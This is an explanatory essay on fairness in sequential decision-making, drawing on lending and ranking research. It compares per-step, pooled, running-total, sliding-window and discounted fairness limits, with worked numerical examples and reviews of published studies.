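| Total of 30 | Absolute average limit of 6 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 30 | 750 |
| | Per-step limit of 10 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 10 | 400 |

If the aim is to cap the largest gap, a per-step limit costs the lender less. To guarantee a gap of at most 10 points in every month, an average limit has to be κ/T = 2 points, which also forces the lender to give up its small gaps in the quiet months. If the aim is to cap the total, an average limit costs less, because the lender can use the permitted disparity in the months when it is most profitable. This leads to a gap of 30 points in month 5, which affects the people who apply that month.

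## Does keeping the limit at every step make the whole fair?

A per-step limit rules out the spikes that an average limit allows. But a lender can keep the gap within κ every month and still end the year with very unequal results. The groups may apply in different months, small gaps may add up, and the lender's decisions may change the people who apply later.

### Equal months, unequal totals

Suppose a lender approves 80% of each group's applicants in month 1 and 20% in month 2. Most of group A applies in month 1, and most of group B applies in month 2.

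| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 72 of 90 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) | 0 |
| Month 2 | 2 of 10 (20%) | 18 of 90 (20%) | 0 |
| Both months | 74 of 100 (74%) | 26 of 100 (26%) | 48 points |

The disparity is zero at both steps, so the lender meets any per-step limit and any limit on the signed or absolute average. But if we divide each group's total approvals over both months by its total applications, the resulting pooled rates are 48 points apart.

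This is an example of *Simpson's paradox*, which the statistician Edward Simpson described in 1951. A comparison within each part of the data gives a different result from the same comparison for the whole. The gap can even reverse direction. If the lender approved 9 of the 10 applicants from group B in month 1 and 27 of the 90 in month 2, B would be 10 points ahead in both months, but its pooled rate would be 36%, 38 points behind A's.

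A group's pooled rate is an average of its monthly rates, weighted by how many of its own applications arrive in each month. Group A's rate is mostly the generous month (0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74), and group B's is mostly the strict one (0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 20 = 26). Write a_t and b_t for the two approval rates in month t, and v_t and w_t for the shares of A's and B's applications that arrive in that month. Then

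pooled gap = Σ v_t (a_t − b_t) + Σ (v_t − w_t) b_t.

The first sum is a weighted average of the monthly disparities, so a per-step limit keeps it within κ. The second sum depends on when the groups apply, and a per-step limit has no effect on it. It is zero if both groups spread their applications over the year the same way, or if B's approval rate never changes. In the example, the second sum accounts for all 48 points.

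Whether those 48 points are unfair depends on why the lender became so much stricter. It may have run short of money, or the applicants in month 2 may have been less likely to repay. But a lender that knows group B applies mostly after the harvest could also raise its cut-off for everyone at that time of year and still pass every monthly check.

### Dividing before or after adding

Researchers disagree about which calculation should define fairness over time. One approach calculates the gap between groups' rates at each step and then adds the gaps. Yin, Raab and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics*, limit the expected sum of the disparities at each step, where a disparity could be, for example, the squared difference in approval rates. The other approach adds up each group's approvals and applications over all steps, then divides total approvals by total applications.

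*Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* defends the second approach with an extreme loan example. At the first step, a bank refuses its only blue applicant and all 100 red applicants. At the second, it approves all 100 blue applicants and the only red one. The approval rates are equal at each step, but overall the bank has approved 100 of 101 blue applicants and 1 of 101 red ones.

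The paper then keeps everything the same except that the one red applicant the bank approves is now among the 100 at the first step.

| | Blue | Red | Gaps at the two steps | Pooled gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 of 1, then 100 of 100 | 0 of 100, then 1 of 1 | 0 and 0 | 98 points |
| Variant | 0 of 1, then 100 of 100 | 1 of 100, then 0 of 1 | −1 and 100 points | 98 points |

The red group gets one loan in both cases. A bank that wants a small sum of gaps will nevertheless prefer the original, because one approval changes the red group's rate by 100 points at the second step and by only 1 point at the first. The paper calls this *temporal discrimination*: people in the same group count for more or less depending on how many others from their group apply at the same time. (Its text has the bank favouring red applicants at the first step, but its figures show a preference for the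 one at the second.)

Its remedy is the *Long-term Benefit Rate*, a group's total supply divided by its total demand. For demographic parity, supply is the number of approved loans and demand is the number of applicants. For equality of opportunity, both count only the applicants who would repay. But the formal definition also discounts later steps, so the measure ignores timing only if the bank sets no discount. With any discount, an approval at the second step counts for less than one at the first.

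A measure that ignores timing can't also count equal rates at every step as fair. It depends only on the totals, so if the original example counted as fair, so would a bank that received all 202 applications in one month and approved 100 blue applicants and 1 red one.

Pooled rates make sense where the lender intends to apply the same standard all year. Someone who applies in March then has the same claim to a loan as someone who applies in June, and it shouldn't matter how many others from the same group applied that month. Pooling also works better when few people from one group apply in some months.

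Monthly rates are better than pooled rates if people compete within a round. A university with a fixed number of places each year can only choose among that year's applicants, so it is natural to compare applicants with others from the same year. Monthly rates are also better if a lender's funds vary for reasons it cannot control and the groups decide for themselves when to apply. Judging the lender by the pooled gap would hold it responsible for when the groups applied.

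Opposite disparities can also cancel out in pooled rates. With 100 applicants from each group every month, a lender could approve 80% of A and 20% of B in month 1, do the reverse in month 2, and finish with a pooled rate of 50% for both. So neither equal monthly rates nor equal pooled rates guarantee the other. Both calculations use the same counts, so a supervisor who can check one can check the other with almost no extra work.

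### Small gaps that add up

A lender can also stay within the monthly limit while always favouring the same group. A gap of κ in one direction adds up to κT after T steps. If the persistent history continued for ten years, with 100 applicants from group B each month, group B would get 1,200 fewer loans.

This build-up is why Du and colleagues require the signed average to tend to zero. They compared their long-term rule with a per-step limit, using data about American adults and a simulated bank that approves anyone it predicts will earn more than $50,000 a year. The per-step method allowed a gap of 4 percentage points between women and men at each of 300 steps, so the total could reach 1,200 points. Under the long-term method, the total eventually oscillated around 300 points, an average of about 1 point per step. In a simulated electricity market with random supply and demand, the total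 under the per-step method grew steadily over all 200 steps.

Their mathematical guarantee is weaker than these results might suggest. When the algorithm doesn't know in advance how conditions will change, the bound on the total grows in proportion to the number of steps raised to the power of two-thirds. The bound on the average therefore halves only when the run becomes eight times as long. A lender that decides once a month would need decades to benefit much from the guarantee.

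The direction of the gaps matters as much as their size. If a 10-point gap favoured A or B at random each month, the typical total after ten years would be about 110 points, because most of the gaps would offset one another. If it always favoured A, the total would be 1,200. A long run of gaps in the same direction is therefore evidence of a cause other than chance, even if each gap is small.

The signed average can reveal a bias that is too small to detect in monthly figures. In the earlier example of a lender with 300 applicants a month, chance alone produced a typical gap of about 6 points, so a supervisor couldn't distinguish a built-in bias of 2 points from noise in any one month. Over 36 months, the noise in the average shrinks to about 1 point (6 divided by the square root of 36), and a steady 2-point gap becomes hard to explain by chance.

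When used alone, a signed sum also lets large disparities cancel, as happened in Du and colleagues' test on Californian electricity data. This is the main objection to their rule, but a lender could combine the rule with a monthly limit, keeping each month's gap within 10 points and the signed average within, say, 2 points. The persistent history would then break the limit on the average, and the alternating history, with its gaps of 30 and −30, would break the monthly limit.

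### Equal approvals can lower a group's scores

The examples of pooling and accumulation leave out how loans affect later applicants. Because defaults damage borrowers' credit records, equal approval rates this month can widen the gap in creditworthiness next month.

Liu and colleagues studied one round of this feedback in 2018. They assumed that the bank needs a higher chance of repayment to expect a profit than the borrower needs to expect a higher score, since a default costs the bank the money it lent and a repayment earns it only the interest. Suppose the bank gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 4 from a default, while the borrower's score rises by 1 or falls by 2. The bank then breaks even on average when borrowers have an 80% chance of repaying, but their scores rise on average if the chance is above 67%.

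Now take 100 people in group B. Twenty of them have a 90% chance of repaying, twenty have a 70% chance, and sixty have a 40% chance. The bank lends to the safest borrowers first.

| Approval rate in group B | Change in B's average score | Bank's profit from B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.14 | 10 |
| 40% | +0.16 | 0 |
| 60% | 0 | −40 |
| 70% | −0.08 | −60 |

Suppose a bank that cares only about profit approves 70% of group A and 20% of a much smaller group B, and B's average score rises. If the bank has to equalise the rates, it loses less by lending to more people in B than by turning away profitable customers in A, so it raises B's rate to about 70%. The monthly disparity is then close to zero, but B's average score falls because too many of its members default. With a per-step limit of 10 points, the bank can stop at 60%, and B's average score stays the same. The rate that raises B's scores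 the most is 40%, which would exceed the limit by 20 points.

Liu and colleagues proved that the disadvantaged group can improve, stagnate or decline under both demographic parity and equality of opportunity. Under their assumption, a bank that maximises profit without any fairness rule never causes a decline, though it may help the group less than it could. Equality of opportunity can lead to fewer loans for the group than profit maximisation does. Neither fairness rule is always better than the other. Their tests on American credit scores from 2003 agreed with the theory.

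Banks still have reasons to consider fairness. If a bank underestimates how reliably group B repays, it lends to too few of its members, and Liu and colleagues found that equal rates then cause harm in fewer cases. Approving more people has a further benefit if refusals make applicants less able to repay, as in Wen and colleagues' model. The average score is also only one measure of how a group fares, since a loan can be worth having even if it might damage the borrower's credit record.

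### How people respond in the long run

Zhang, Tu and colleagues followed the process over many rounds in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (2020). In their model, each person is either qualified or not, and the decision-maker sees only an imperfect sign of this, such as a test score. After each decision, some people gain qualification and others lose it. At every step, the decision-maker maximises its immediate benefit while keeping approval rates equal, under demographic parity or equality of opportunity.

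If these changes happen at constant rates, the share of qualified people settles at a level that doesn't depend on where it started:

long-run share = g / (g + l),

where g is the fraction of unqualified people who gain a qualification at each step and l is the fraction of qualified people who lose theirs. With g = 20% and l = 10%, two-thirds of the group end up qualified. If g is only 10%, the share is one-half. Two groups that begin equal can therefore end up far apart if they respond to decisions differently.

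Decisions affect g and l in two opposing ways. Approval can give people resources or encouragement, which Zhang and colleagues call the "leg-up" effect, but it can also reduce their reason to make an effort, which they call the "lack of motivation" effect. They considered groups whose test scores reflect qualification equally well but who respond differently to decisions. For example, richer students may be able to afford more preparation after a rejection. Equal approvals at every step narrow the long-run gap in qualification or leave it unchanged if the leg-up effect dominates, and widen it or leave it unchanged if lack of motivation dominates. The rule leads to more approvals for the disadvantaged group in both cases, so its effect on the gap depends on whether approval helps people become or stay qualified.

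Equal treatment can also create a gap between groups. If the groups would have reached the same qualification rate under an unconstrained policy, but their test scores reflect qualification differently, either fairness rule drives those rates apart.

Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations that started from real data on credit scores and reoffending. In the credit simulations, demographic parity generally brought white and African American borrowers to similar repayment rates when both groups responded to decisions in the same way. The inequality grew when African American borrowers were less likely to become or remain good payers after the same decision. The data did not follow people over time, and the researchers chose the rules by which people changed, so the results show only what could happen to borrowers under those rules.

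A decision-maker that doesn't have to satisfy the fairness rule at every step can sometimes use separate cut-offs to bring both groups to the same qualification rate. Zhang and colleagues prove that this is possible when either effect dominates throughout and the ranges of rates the two groups can reach overlap. If the ranges don't overlap, no choice of cut-offs will work, and only direct support, such as training, can close the gap. In their model, support that makes people more likely to gain or keep a qualification always raises the long-run rate.

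### Limiting the gap in qualifications

Several later papers therefore treat equal decisions and equal qualifications as separate requirements. In *Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, Hu and Zhang (2022) argue that fairness at each step does not correct past discrimination and that long-term fairness does not limit bias in single decisions, so their method imposes both. In *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Lear and Zhang (2024) define long-term fairness as the two groups having the same distribution of features, such as credit scores. A bank may equalise approvals by using a lower cut-off for one group without bringing the groups' scores closer together.

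That bank must keep using separate cut-offs as long as the scores differ. If the gap in scores grows, the difference between the cut-offs must grow too. Yin and colleagues describe this as a trap in which short-term fairness widens the underlying disparity and requires increasingly large and costly interventions. In their simulations, learning algorithms could avoid this trap by accepting lower returns at first.

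The choice of long-term target matters too. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) proposes giving both groups the same average expected gain in qualification. This prevents a policy from helping one group advance faster, but it doesn't close an existing gap. If group A starts at 70 and group B at 50 and both gain 10, B is still 20 behind. Hu, Lear and Zhang chose equal distributions as their target, which would require B to gain more.

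Another option is to leave the decision rule alone and help applicants meet it. Gumucio and Zhang (2026), in *Algorithmic recourse in sequential decision-making for long-term fairness*, study advice on what people could do to get a better decision, such as take a training course. They measure the gap in approvals at each step and the distance between the groups' profiles over time. In tests on synthetic and partly synthetic data, repeating advice designed for a single decision could make unfairness build up. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, spreading the effort over several steps is never worse than leaving it all to the last one.

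### What it costs to close the gap

Jabbari and Wang ask how much profit a lender loses if it has to limit the gap in scores between groups. Their model of lending mainly follows that of Liu and colleagues, but they use a different fairness rule, which requires the groups' average scores to differ by at most a tolerance, α, after the lender's decisions take effect.

The model divides borrowers into three categories, matching the people with repayment chances of 90%, 70% and 40% in the earlier example. Loans to the safest borrowers are profitable and raise the borrowers' scores. "Investment candidates" are people on whom the lender expects to lose money, although a loan would probably raise their scores. Loans to everyone else are bad for both the lender and the borrower.

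Jabbari and Wang express the *price of fairness* as a share of the lender's profit:

1 − (best profit under the fairness rule / best profit without it).

They take the highest value this can reach in any population. In a single round, that maximum approaches 1 as the tolerance approaches zero. A simplified version of their proof shows why. Suppose everyone in A is certain to repay, and each loan raises the borrower's score by one unit. Everyone in B repays half the time, which is just enough for the lender to break even and for B's average score to stay the same. If A's average score is already 0.01 units ahead and the tolerance is 0.05, the lender can lend to only 4% of A. It gives up 96% of its profit, and nobody in B gains anything.

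The lender can lose just as much profit when the groups are almost identical. Suppose 99% of the people in each group have the same low score and would be harmed by a loan. The other 1% are certain to repay in A, but the lender would only break even on them in B. All the lender's profit comes from that 1% of A, so a strict enough rule removes nearly all of the profit. This requires a very small tolerance. Lending to the whole 1% raises A's average by only 0.01 units, so a tolerance of 0.05 would not restrict the lender at all. The proof also excludes loans that are bad for both sides, which a lender could otherwise use to lower A's average.

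Over many rounds, the lender can narrow the gap by raising scores instead of holding A back. Jabbari and Wang analyse a policy that lends to profitable borrowers and investment candidates in both groups. These borrowers' scores tend to rise to the maximum, after which the lender earns the full profit from them, so its losses come mainly at the beginning. If the investment costs as much as five rounds of full profit, the lender gives up 50% of its profit over 10 rounds but only 5% over 100.

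This result depends on strong assumptions. An amount β of A's advantage must come from people who are eligible for loans. Each success must cut the risk of default by at least two-thirds, and people with the maximum score must never default. All eligible borrowers must also be very reliable from the start. With scores up to 100 and β equal to 10 points, their risk of default would have to be around 1% or lower. The lender expects to lose money on an investment candidate, so if the candidate's risk is 1%, a default would have to cost the lender at least 99 times what a repayment earns. Few real borrowers would be investment candidates under these conditions.

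The theorem guarantees, with a probability of at least 99%, that the gap shrinks by more than half of β, but not that it closes completely. The price of fairness becomes small only if the tolerance is at least β plus an allowance for the people who never receive loans. The policy also stops lending to anyone who defaults once, so a group's average can improve while some of its members permanently lose access to loans.

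A second version needs weaker assumptions about defaults. The lender makes several loans to each person before updating the score, so one unlucky outcome matters less. The price of fairness then tends to zero. However, this version assumes that the expected change in score is positive at every score, which, as written, rules out anyone whom a loan would be expected to harm.

The tests give some support to the theory. Jabbari and Wang first tested single rounds, using synthetic scores and the real credit scores of Black and white Americans. The price of fairness fell to zero in both, but the real data required a looser tolerance. For the long-term test, they simulated a million people over 100 rounds, with two groups whose average scores started at 90 and 70. They compared the investment policy with one that maximised immediate profit, one that allowed a small gap in expected scores, and one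 that forced the expected gap to zero at every step. The investment policy reduced the gap and earned more than the other three, even though the simulated default risks didn't fall as quickly as the theory assumes. All the data in this test were synthetic, so it cannot show how real borrowers would respond over 100 rounds.

The investment policy puts no limit on the gap in approval rates. If more people in group B start with scores too low for a loan to help them, B will have a lower approval rate in the early rounds. A supervisor who enforces a monthly limit on that gap could then stop the policy before the scores have time to rise.

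## What can be required when equality at every step is impossible?

Sometimes no decision-maker could meet a per-step limit, because only one person can receive what is on offer or because the two groups never appear at the same step. A supervisor then needs a rule that takes earlier steps into account.

### One doughnut a day

Alamdari and colleagues use the example of children sharing doughnuts. Suppose one doughnut arrives each day for three children, A, B and C, and nobody may cut it. Economists call such a good *indivisible*. Kidneys, jobs and school places are other examples.

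If three children are given one doughnut a day and it goes whole to one of them, that child is a doughnut ahead of the other two that day. The only way to keep the daily gap to half a doughnut is to throw the doughnut away. Every possible choice meets a limit of one doughnut, including giving it to the same child every day for a month, so no per-step limit can distinguish turn-taking from favouritism. The difference is obvious over a longer period. In 24 days each child can have eight doughnuts, and Alamdari and colleagues count a split of 6, 8 and 10 as unfair to the first child and in favour of the third.

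*Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the other obstacle. A credit card company decides which transactions to check for fraud, and wants to check customers from different continents equally often. Because of time zones, at some hours there are transactions from only one continent. The company can therefore compare how often it checks each continent's customers only over a period long enough to include transactions from each.

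Making each step as equal as possible can still let inequality build up over time. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) gives an example in which Alice and Bob divide a cake and a doughnut in every round, one each. Both value the doughnut at 0.5, but Alice values the cake at 0.2 and Bob values it at 0.3. The worse-off person therefore gets 0.3 if Alice has the doughnut and only 0.2 if Bob has it. A rule that maximizes the worse-off person's value in each round gives Alice the doughnut every time. She gains 0.2 on Bob per round and is 10 ahead after 50 rounds. A rule that took past rounds into account could give her the doughnut in three rounds out of five, which would leave them level.

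### The top place in a ranking

Websites that rank people face the doughnut problem with every search. Users looking for a room or a driver look mostly at the first few results, so two hosts with the same rating get very different amounts of attention. In *Equity of Attention*, Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018) argue that attention should be proportional to relevance, meaning how well someone fits the search. They measure both as shares that add up to 1 in each ranking. No single ranking can achieve this if several people are equally relevant, because only one of them can be first.

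They therefore apply the requirement to a series of rankings. Let A_i be the attention that person i has received in all rankings so far, and R_i the sum of that person's relevance scores. The series is fair if A_i / R_i is the same for everyone. Biega and colleagues call this *amortised fairness*, after the practice of spreading a cost over time. They measure unfairness as the total distance between what people received and what they deserved:

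|A_1 − R_1| + |A_2 − R_2| + … + |A_n − R_n|.

Suppose that 100 people are equally relevant and whoever is first gets all the attention. Each person then deserves 0.01 of the attention per ranking. If the order never changes, the person at the top gets 0.99 too much each time and the other 99 each get 0.01 too little, so unfairness grows by 1.98 per ranking and reaches 198 after 100 rankings. If everyone takes one turn at the top, unfairness rises to 50 after 50 rankings and falls back to zero after 100.

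Perfect balance therefore comes only once in every n rankings. Biega and colleagues tested the method on Airbnb listings, with 1,728 in Geneva, 3,944 in Boston and 4,529 in Hong Kong. When all the attention went to the top place, unfairness came close to zero about once in as many rankings as the city had listings. A host whose turn comes last may have to wait for thousands of searches. Unfairness fluctuated less when attention was spread over several places.

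Taking turns does not make the results worse if people are equally relevant. Otherwise the website must sometimes put a less relevant person first, which makes the results worse for whoever is searching. Biega and colleagues set a minimum quality for every ranking, but balance attention only across the series, as far as this minimum permits. The minimum can prevent balancing completely. In a simulation where relevance fell steeply from one person to the next and only the top place counted, requiring at least half of the original quality prevented any reordering, and unfairness kept growing.

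Adding up attention also assumes that every step is alike. Balagopalan, Wang and colleagues, including Biega, point out in *What's in a Query* (2025) that attention can be unwelcome. Two equally good dentists might each be listed first once, one in a search for the best dentists and the other in a search for dentists with complaints against them. They get equal attention, but it affects their businesses differently. Balagopalan and colleagues call this *fairwashing*, because the ranking appears fairer than it is. They propose taking account of whether a search is favourable, and judging the system by the person it treats worst instead of by a sum over everyone. The same caution applies to any rule that adds up steps. For example, a loan in a month when a shopkeeper must buy stock may be worth more than the same loan later.

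### What each party has received so far

Amortised fairness does not specify when to check the balance. Alamdari and colleagues distinguish four possibilities. In each, a supervisor looks at the *status* of every party, such as the number of doughnuts each child has received so far.

| Kind of fairness | When the supervisor checks |
|---|---|
| Long-term | Once, at the end |
| Periodic | At regular intervals, such as every three months |
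| Anytime | After every step |
| Bounded | Whenever a chosen condition holds, such as after each dozen doughnuts |

Anytime fairness compares everything two parties have received from the first step up to the current one, whereas a per-step limit compares only what they receive at the current step. If the parties differ only in what they have received, their difference in status at step t is the running total of the disparities, d_1 + d_2 + … + d_t.

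Their vaccine example illustrates the distinction. Under the economical plan, country A gets 20,000 doses a month for two months, then country B gets the same. Under the equal plan, each country gets 10,000 doses a month. The table adds a third plan, which alternates monthly shipments of 20,000 between the countries.

| Thousands of doses | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
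| Economical plan: disparity | 20 | 20 | −20 | −20 |
| Economical plan: running total | 20 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Alternating plan: disparity | 20 | −20 | 20 | −20 |
| Alternating plan: running total | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Equal plan: disparity and running total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A per-step limit treats the economical and alternating plans the same, since every monthly gap is 20,000 doses in both. A limit on the running total can separate them, because country A is 40,000 doses ahead after two months under the economical plan but never more than 20,000 ahead under the alternating plan. Checking the running total every two months would show no difference between the countries under the alternating plan.

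The two ways of judging also disagree about month 3 of the economical plan, when Country B receives all the doses. Taken alone, that month is as unequal as month 1, but it halves A's lead. An equal split would satisfy any per-step limit but leave A 40,000 doses ahead.

Alamdari and colleagues also add up each party's distance from the average at every check, to account for how long someone has to wait. Under the economical plan, A is above the average by 10,000, 20,000, 10,000 and 0 doses in the four months, a total of 40,000. Under the alternating plan, the total is 20,000. Both plans end with the parties equal, but the wait is worse under the economical plan.

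COVAX, the programme that distributed Covid vaccines internationally, worked in a similar way. It aimed for participating countries to progress at the same rate. According to Alamdari and colleagues, its allocation algorithm took into account how many doses each country had already received through the programme.

Alamdari and colleagues' definitions produce a score, but a supervisor must still choose how to combine the checks. Averaging them would let good months offset a bad one, just as an average limit does. The alternative they mention, counting only the worst check, leads to a simple limit.

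### A limit on the running total

A *running-total limit* of B requires that

|d_1 + d_2 + … + d_t| ≤ B for every t from 1 to T.

With B = 30 points, the lender's three five-month histories give these results:

| History | Monthly disparities | Running totals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 30, −30, 30, −30, 0 | 30, 0, 30, 0, 0 | Passes |
| Spike | 2, 2, 2, 2, 30 | 2, 4, 6, 8, 38 | Fails in month 5 |
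| Persistent | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | Fails in month 4 |

Only the persistent history passed the per-step limit of 10 points. It fails the running-total limit, which only the alternating history passes. The running-total limit suits cases where the same people return at every step and can take turns. If different people apply each month, the per-step limit protects them better.

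The running-total limit does restrict single steps, though loosely. Each disparity is the difference between two successive running totals. Neither of them can exceed B in size, so no disparity can exceed 2B, which is 60 points here. The same argument works for any stretch of w steps, so the signed average over that stretch is at most

2B / w.

With B = 30, this comes to 5 points over a year and half a point over ten years. A lender under this limit can't keep favouring one group, however small the monthly gap. A lender that meets the limit also meets Du and colleagues' requirement that the signed average should tend to zero.

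But a lender can also exceed a fixed limit by chance. Chance alone gave the lender with 300 applicants a month a typical gap of about 6 points. Such gaps partly cancel, but their total still drifts and would typically pass 30 points within two or three years. To stay within the limit, the lender would have to favour whichever group had fallen behind. That is easy with doughnuts, but with loans it may mean using a lower cut-off for one group.

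Correcting an earlier imbalance always requires some inequality now. *Temporal Fairness in Decision Making Problems* (Torres, Zehtabi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two lecturers. Over four semesters, one has taught 8.5 courses and the other 3.5, and the department now has three more to assign. If each lecturer takes 1.5, the semester is equal but the gap stays at 5 courses, and it will remain there as long as every later semester is equal too. If the second lecturer takes all three, the gap falls to 2, and a split of 0.5 and 2.5 in the next semester closes it.

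Planning ahead can change the best choice. Suppose the department knows that the first lecturer can't teach next semester. If the second lecturer taught all three courses in both semesters, they would end up one course ahead of the first. The better plan is to give the first lecturer 0.5 courses and the second 2.5 now, then give the second all three next semester, which closes the gap.

### Looking back a fixed distance

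A running total includes every past step, so a lender's mistake from ten years ago still counts, even if its managers and customers have all changed since. An alternative is a *sliding window*, which covers only the most recent w steps. With a twelve-month window, the supervisor checks each month whether the average disparity over the last twelve months is within the limit.

Limiting the average gap over a sliding 12-month window is stricter than limiting it over each calendar year. Suppose the limit is 5 points, and a lender has a 60-point gap in December, another in January, and equal treatment in all the other months. Both calendar years pass with an average of 5 points, but any 12-month window that includes both months averages 10 points and fails. To meet the sliding limit, the lender would have to keep the two gaps at least twelve months apart.

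Cimpean and colleagues warn that fairness over a window of one length does not guarantee fairness over shorter windows within it or over longer ones. However, if the average of the monthly gaps is within 10 points in every three-month window, it is also within 10 points over a year, because a year consists of four such windows. The total of the monthly gaps can still grow. If the lender instead pools approvals within each window, the gap over the year can exceed 10 points even when the gap in every three-month window is within 10, because of Simpson's paradox.

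Cimpean and colleagues tried several window sizes in two simulations. In one, a learning algorithm built a team of 100 from applicants who resembled the Belgian population, and the researchers compared its treatment of men and women. In the other, the algorithm checked up to 1,000 card transactions in a simulated week. The customers came from two continents with different fraud rates.

In hiring, the window size had little effect on equality between men and women. It had more effect on whether similar applicants received similar decisions, and longer windows let the algorithm improve on this without hiring worse teams. In fraud detection, longer windows improved results on the measures that compared the continents. The researchers suggest that a longer window gives the algorithm more time to correct earlier unfairness. Some of the improvement could also come from the measurement, because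 the algorithm's fairness scores depend on the window and chance gaps shrink when a score covers more decisions.

A limit on the average over a moving window also lets large gaps recur. In the month when a 60-point gap drops out of the window, the average falls by 5 points, and the lender is free to repeat the gap.

### Letting the past fade

A *fading memory* avoids the edge by reducing the weight of every past step a little at a time. Kumar and Yeoh keep a record Z for each person and update it with the formula

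Z_t = γ · Z_(t−1) + u_t,

where u_t is what the person receives at step t and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. A benefit from k steps ago has the weight γ^k. If γ is 0, only the present step counts. If γ is 1, nothing fades and Z is the person's full total.

The *half-life*, ln(1/2) / ln(γ), is the number of steps after which a benefit counts half as much. Kumar and Yeoh also calculate an *effective window*, 1 / (1 − γ), the number of equally weighted steps that would have the same total weight as all the discounted steps.

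| γ | Half-life in steps | Effective window in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3.1 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 6.6 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 100 |

A lender that wants a monthly disparity to lose half its weight in a year would choose a γ of about 0.944.

If each group has such a record, the difference between the two records is the running total with older months given less weight. With γ = 0.9 and a limit of 30, the three histories get the same results as before, because five months is too short for the weights to fall much. The spike history exceeds the limit in month 5, at 36.2, the persistent history exceeds it in month 4, at 34.4, and the alternating history stays within it.

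Over longer periods, fading memory removes the main protection of a running-total limit, which is that no bias can last. If the gap is a steady g points, the fading total levels off at g / (1 − γ), so a limit of B permits a permanent gap of up to B(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and B = 30, the lender can favour group A by 3 points every month without ever breaking the limit, although the full total reaches 360 points after ten years.

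Discounting also raises the fairness score without closing old gaps, because it gives older semesters less weight. Torres and colleagues calculated how long their two lecturers would take to reach a score of 0.99 out of 1 if every new semester was equal. It took 2, 5 and 26 semesters with γ at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.9, respectively. In all three cases, the first lecturer had still taught five more courses than the second.

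Kumar and Yeoh defend fading with the case of a latecomer. Alice is alone for ten steps and receives something at each one, and Bob joins at step 11. A rule with full memory that favours whoever has less would give Bob everything until he caught up with her. They suggest that this could be unfair to Alice, since she took nothing from Bob while he was absent. If each step brings one unit, Bob gets the next ten units under full memory. With γ = 0.9, Alice's record is 6.5 when Bob arrives and keeps shrinking, so Bob's record passes hers after he receives five units.

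A system can also treat latecomers reasonably without fading. In the ranking system of Biega and colleagues, people are entitled to attention only for the searches in which they appear. A newcomer has received nothing and deserves nothing yet, and ranks between those who have had too much attention and those who have had too little. For Alice and Bob, this means counting from the day Bob joined. Alice owes him nothing at that point, and a real imbalance that arises later doesn't fade.

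Their other, practical argument is that full totals grow without limit, so an algorithm that learns from them keeps receiving numbers it has not received before. A fading record, by contrast, can never exceed the largest single benefit divided by 1 − γ. Kumar and Yeoh tested the consequences in a simulation with ten people, two of whom always had a high need. At each step the algorithm chose two people to receive an item. The runs lasted from 100 to 10,000 steps, and they repeated each set-up ten times.

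With full memory, the algorithm learned to share fairly in runs of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it did no better than an algorithm with no memory. With fading memory, it kept inequality low even in the longest runs, and γ = 0.99 worked well for both fairness measures tested.

This evidence covers only one way of training an algorithm, so it doesn't show that full memory makes a bad fairness rule. The researchers gave the algorithm each person's total, but a fair allocator only needs to know who is ahead and by how much. Those differences stay small as long as the allocator shares evenly. For example, a parent who hands out one doughnut a day can remember whose turn it is without counting every doughnut so far.

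### Fair today and fair overall

Some decision-makers want equality both at each step and in total. Fair-division theory, a branch of economics and computer science, shows how much of this is possible with indivisible goods.

Since exact equality is impossible, researchers use a weaker standard. A division is *envy-free up to one good*, or EF1, if whenever one person envies another, removing some one good from the other's share would end the envy. Suppose two goods arrive each day, and both A and B value them at 6 and 3. If A takes the better one on the first day and B takes the other, B envies A. Without that better good, A would have nothing, so the division is EF1.

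If A takes the better good every day, each day is EF1. But after three days A has 18 and B has 9, and removing one good still leaves A with 12, so the total is not EF1. If every day were exactly envy-free, the total would be too, but EF1 allows a small gap each day, and those gaps can add up. They also add up in the lender's persistent history.

In *Temporal Fair Division* (2025), Cookson, Ebadian and Shah distinguish fairness *per day*, fairness *overall*, which is judged only by the final totals, and fairness *up to each day*, which is judged by the totals after every day and is a form of anytime fairness. They ask which combinations of the three a planner can always achieve if the goods for all days are known in advance.

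| Requirement | Two people | Three or more |
|---|---|---|
| EF1 per day | Always possible | Always possible |
| EF1 overall | Always possible | Always possible |
| EF1 up to each day | Always possible | Not always possible |
| Per day and over time together | EF1 per day and up to each day | EF1 per day, with a weaker standard overall |

For two people, the planner finds two EF1 divisions of each day's goods. If the planner used one today and the other tomorrow on an identical set of goods, neither person would envy the other. In the example, these divisions are the two ways of handing out the 6 and the 3. The planner works through the days in order and picks whichever division favours the person who is behind.

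Because two people can value the same goods differently, each may come to prefer the other's share. The planner then switches who gets each good assigned since the shares were last even, which removes the envy on both sides. The planner has to know the goods in advance because this step revises a plan before anyone has received anything.

Cookson and colleagues cite a proof by He and colleagues that, with three or more people, some sequences of goods make EF1 up to each day impossible, even if the planner knows all the goods in advance. The planner can still make each day's allocation EF1 on its own and meet a weaker standard at the end, *proportionality up to one good*. Under this standard, each of the n people would have at least 1/n of the total value, by their own estimate, if they received one more good.

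In this method, people take turns choosing. Each day, everyone gets one pick before anyone gets a second, which keeps that day fair. The planner can use any order within each round, and chooses the orders for all the days together so that the totals are fair too.

Cookson and colleagues left open whether three or more people can always be given allocations that are EF1 up to each day when the same goods arrive every day, or when everyone ranks the goods in the same order.

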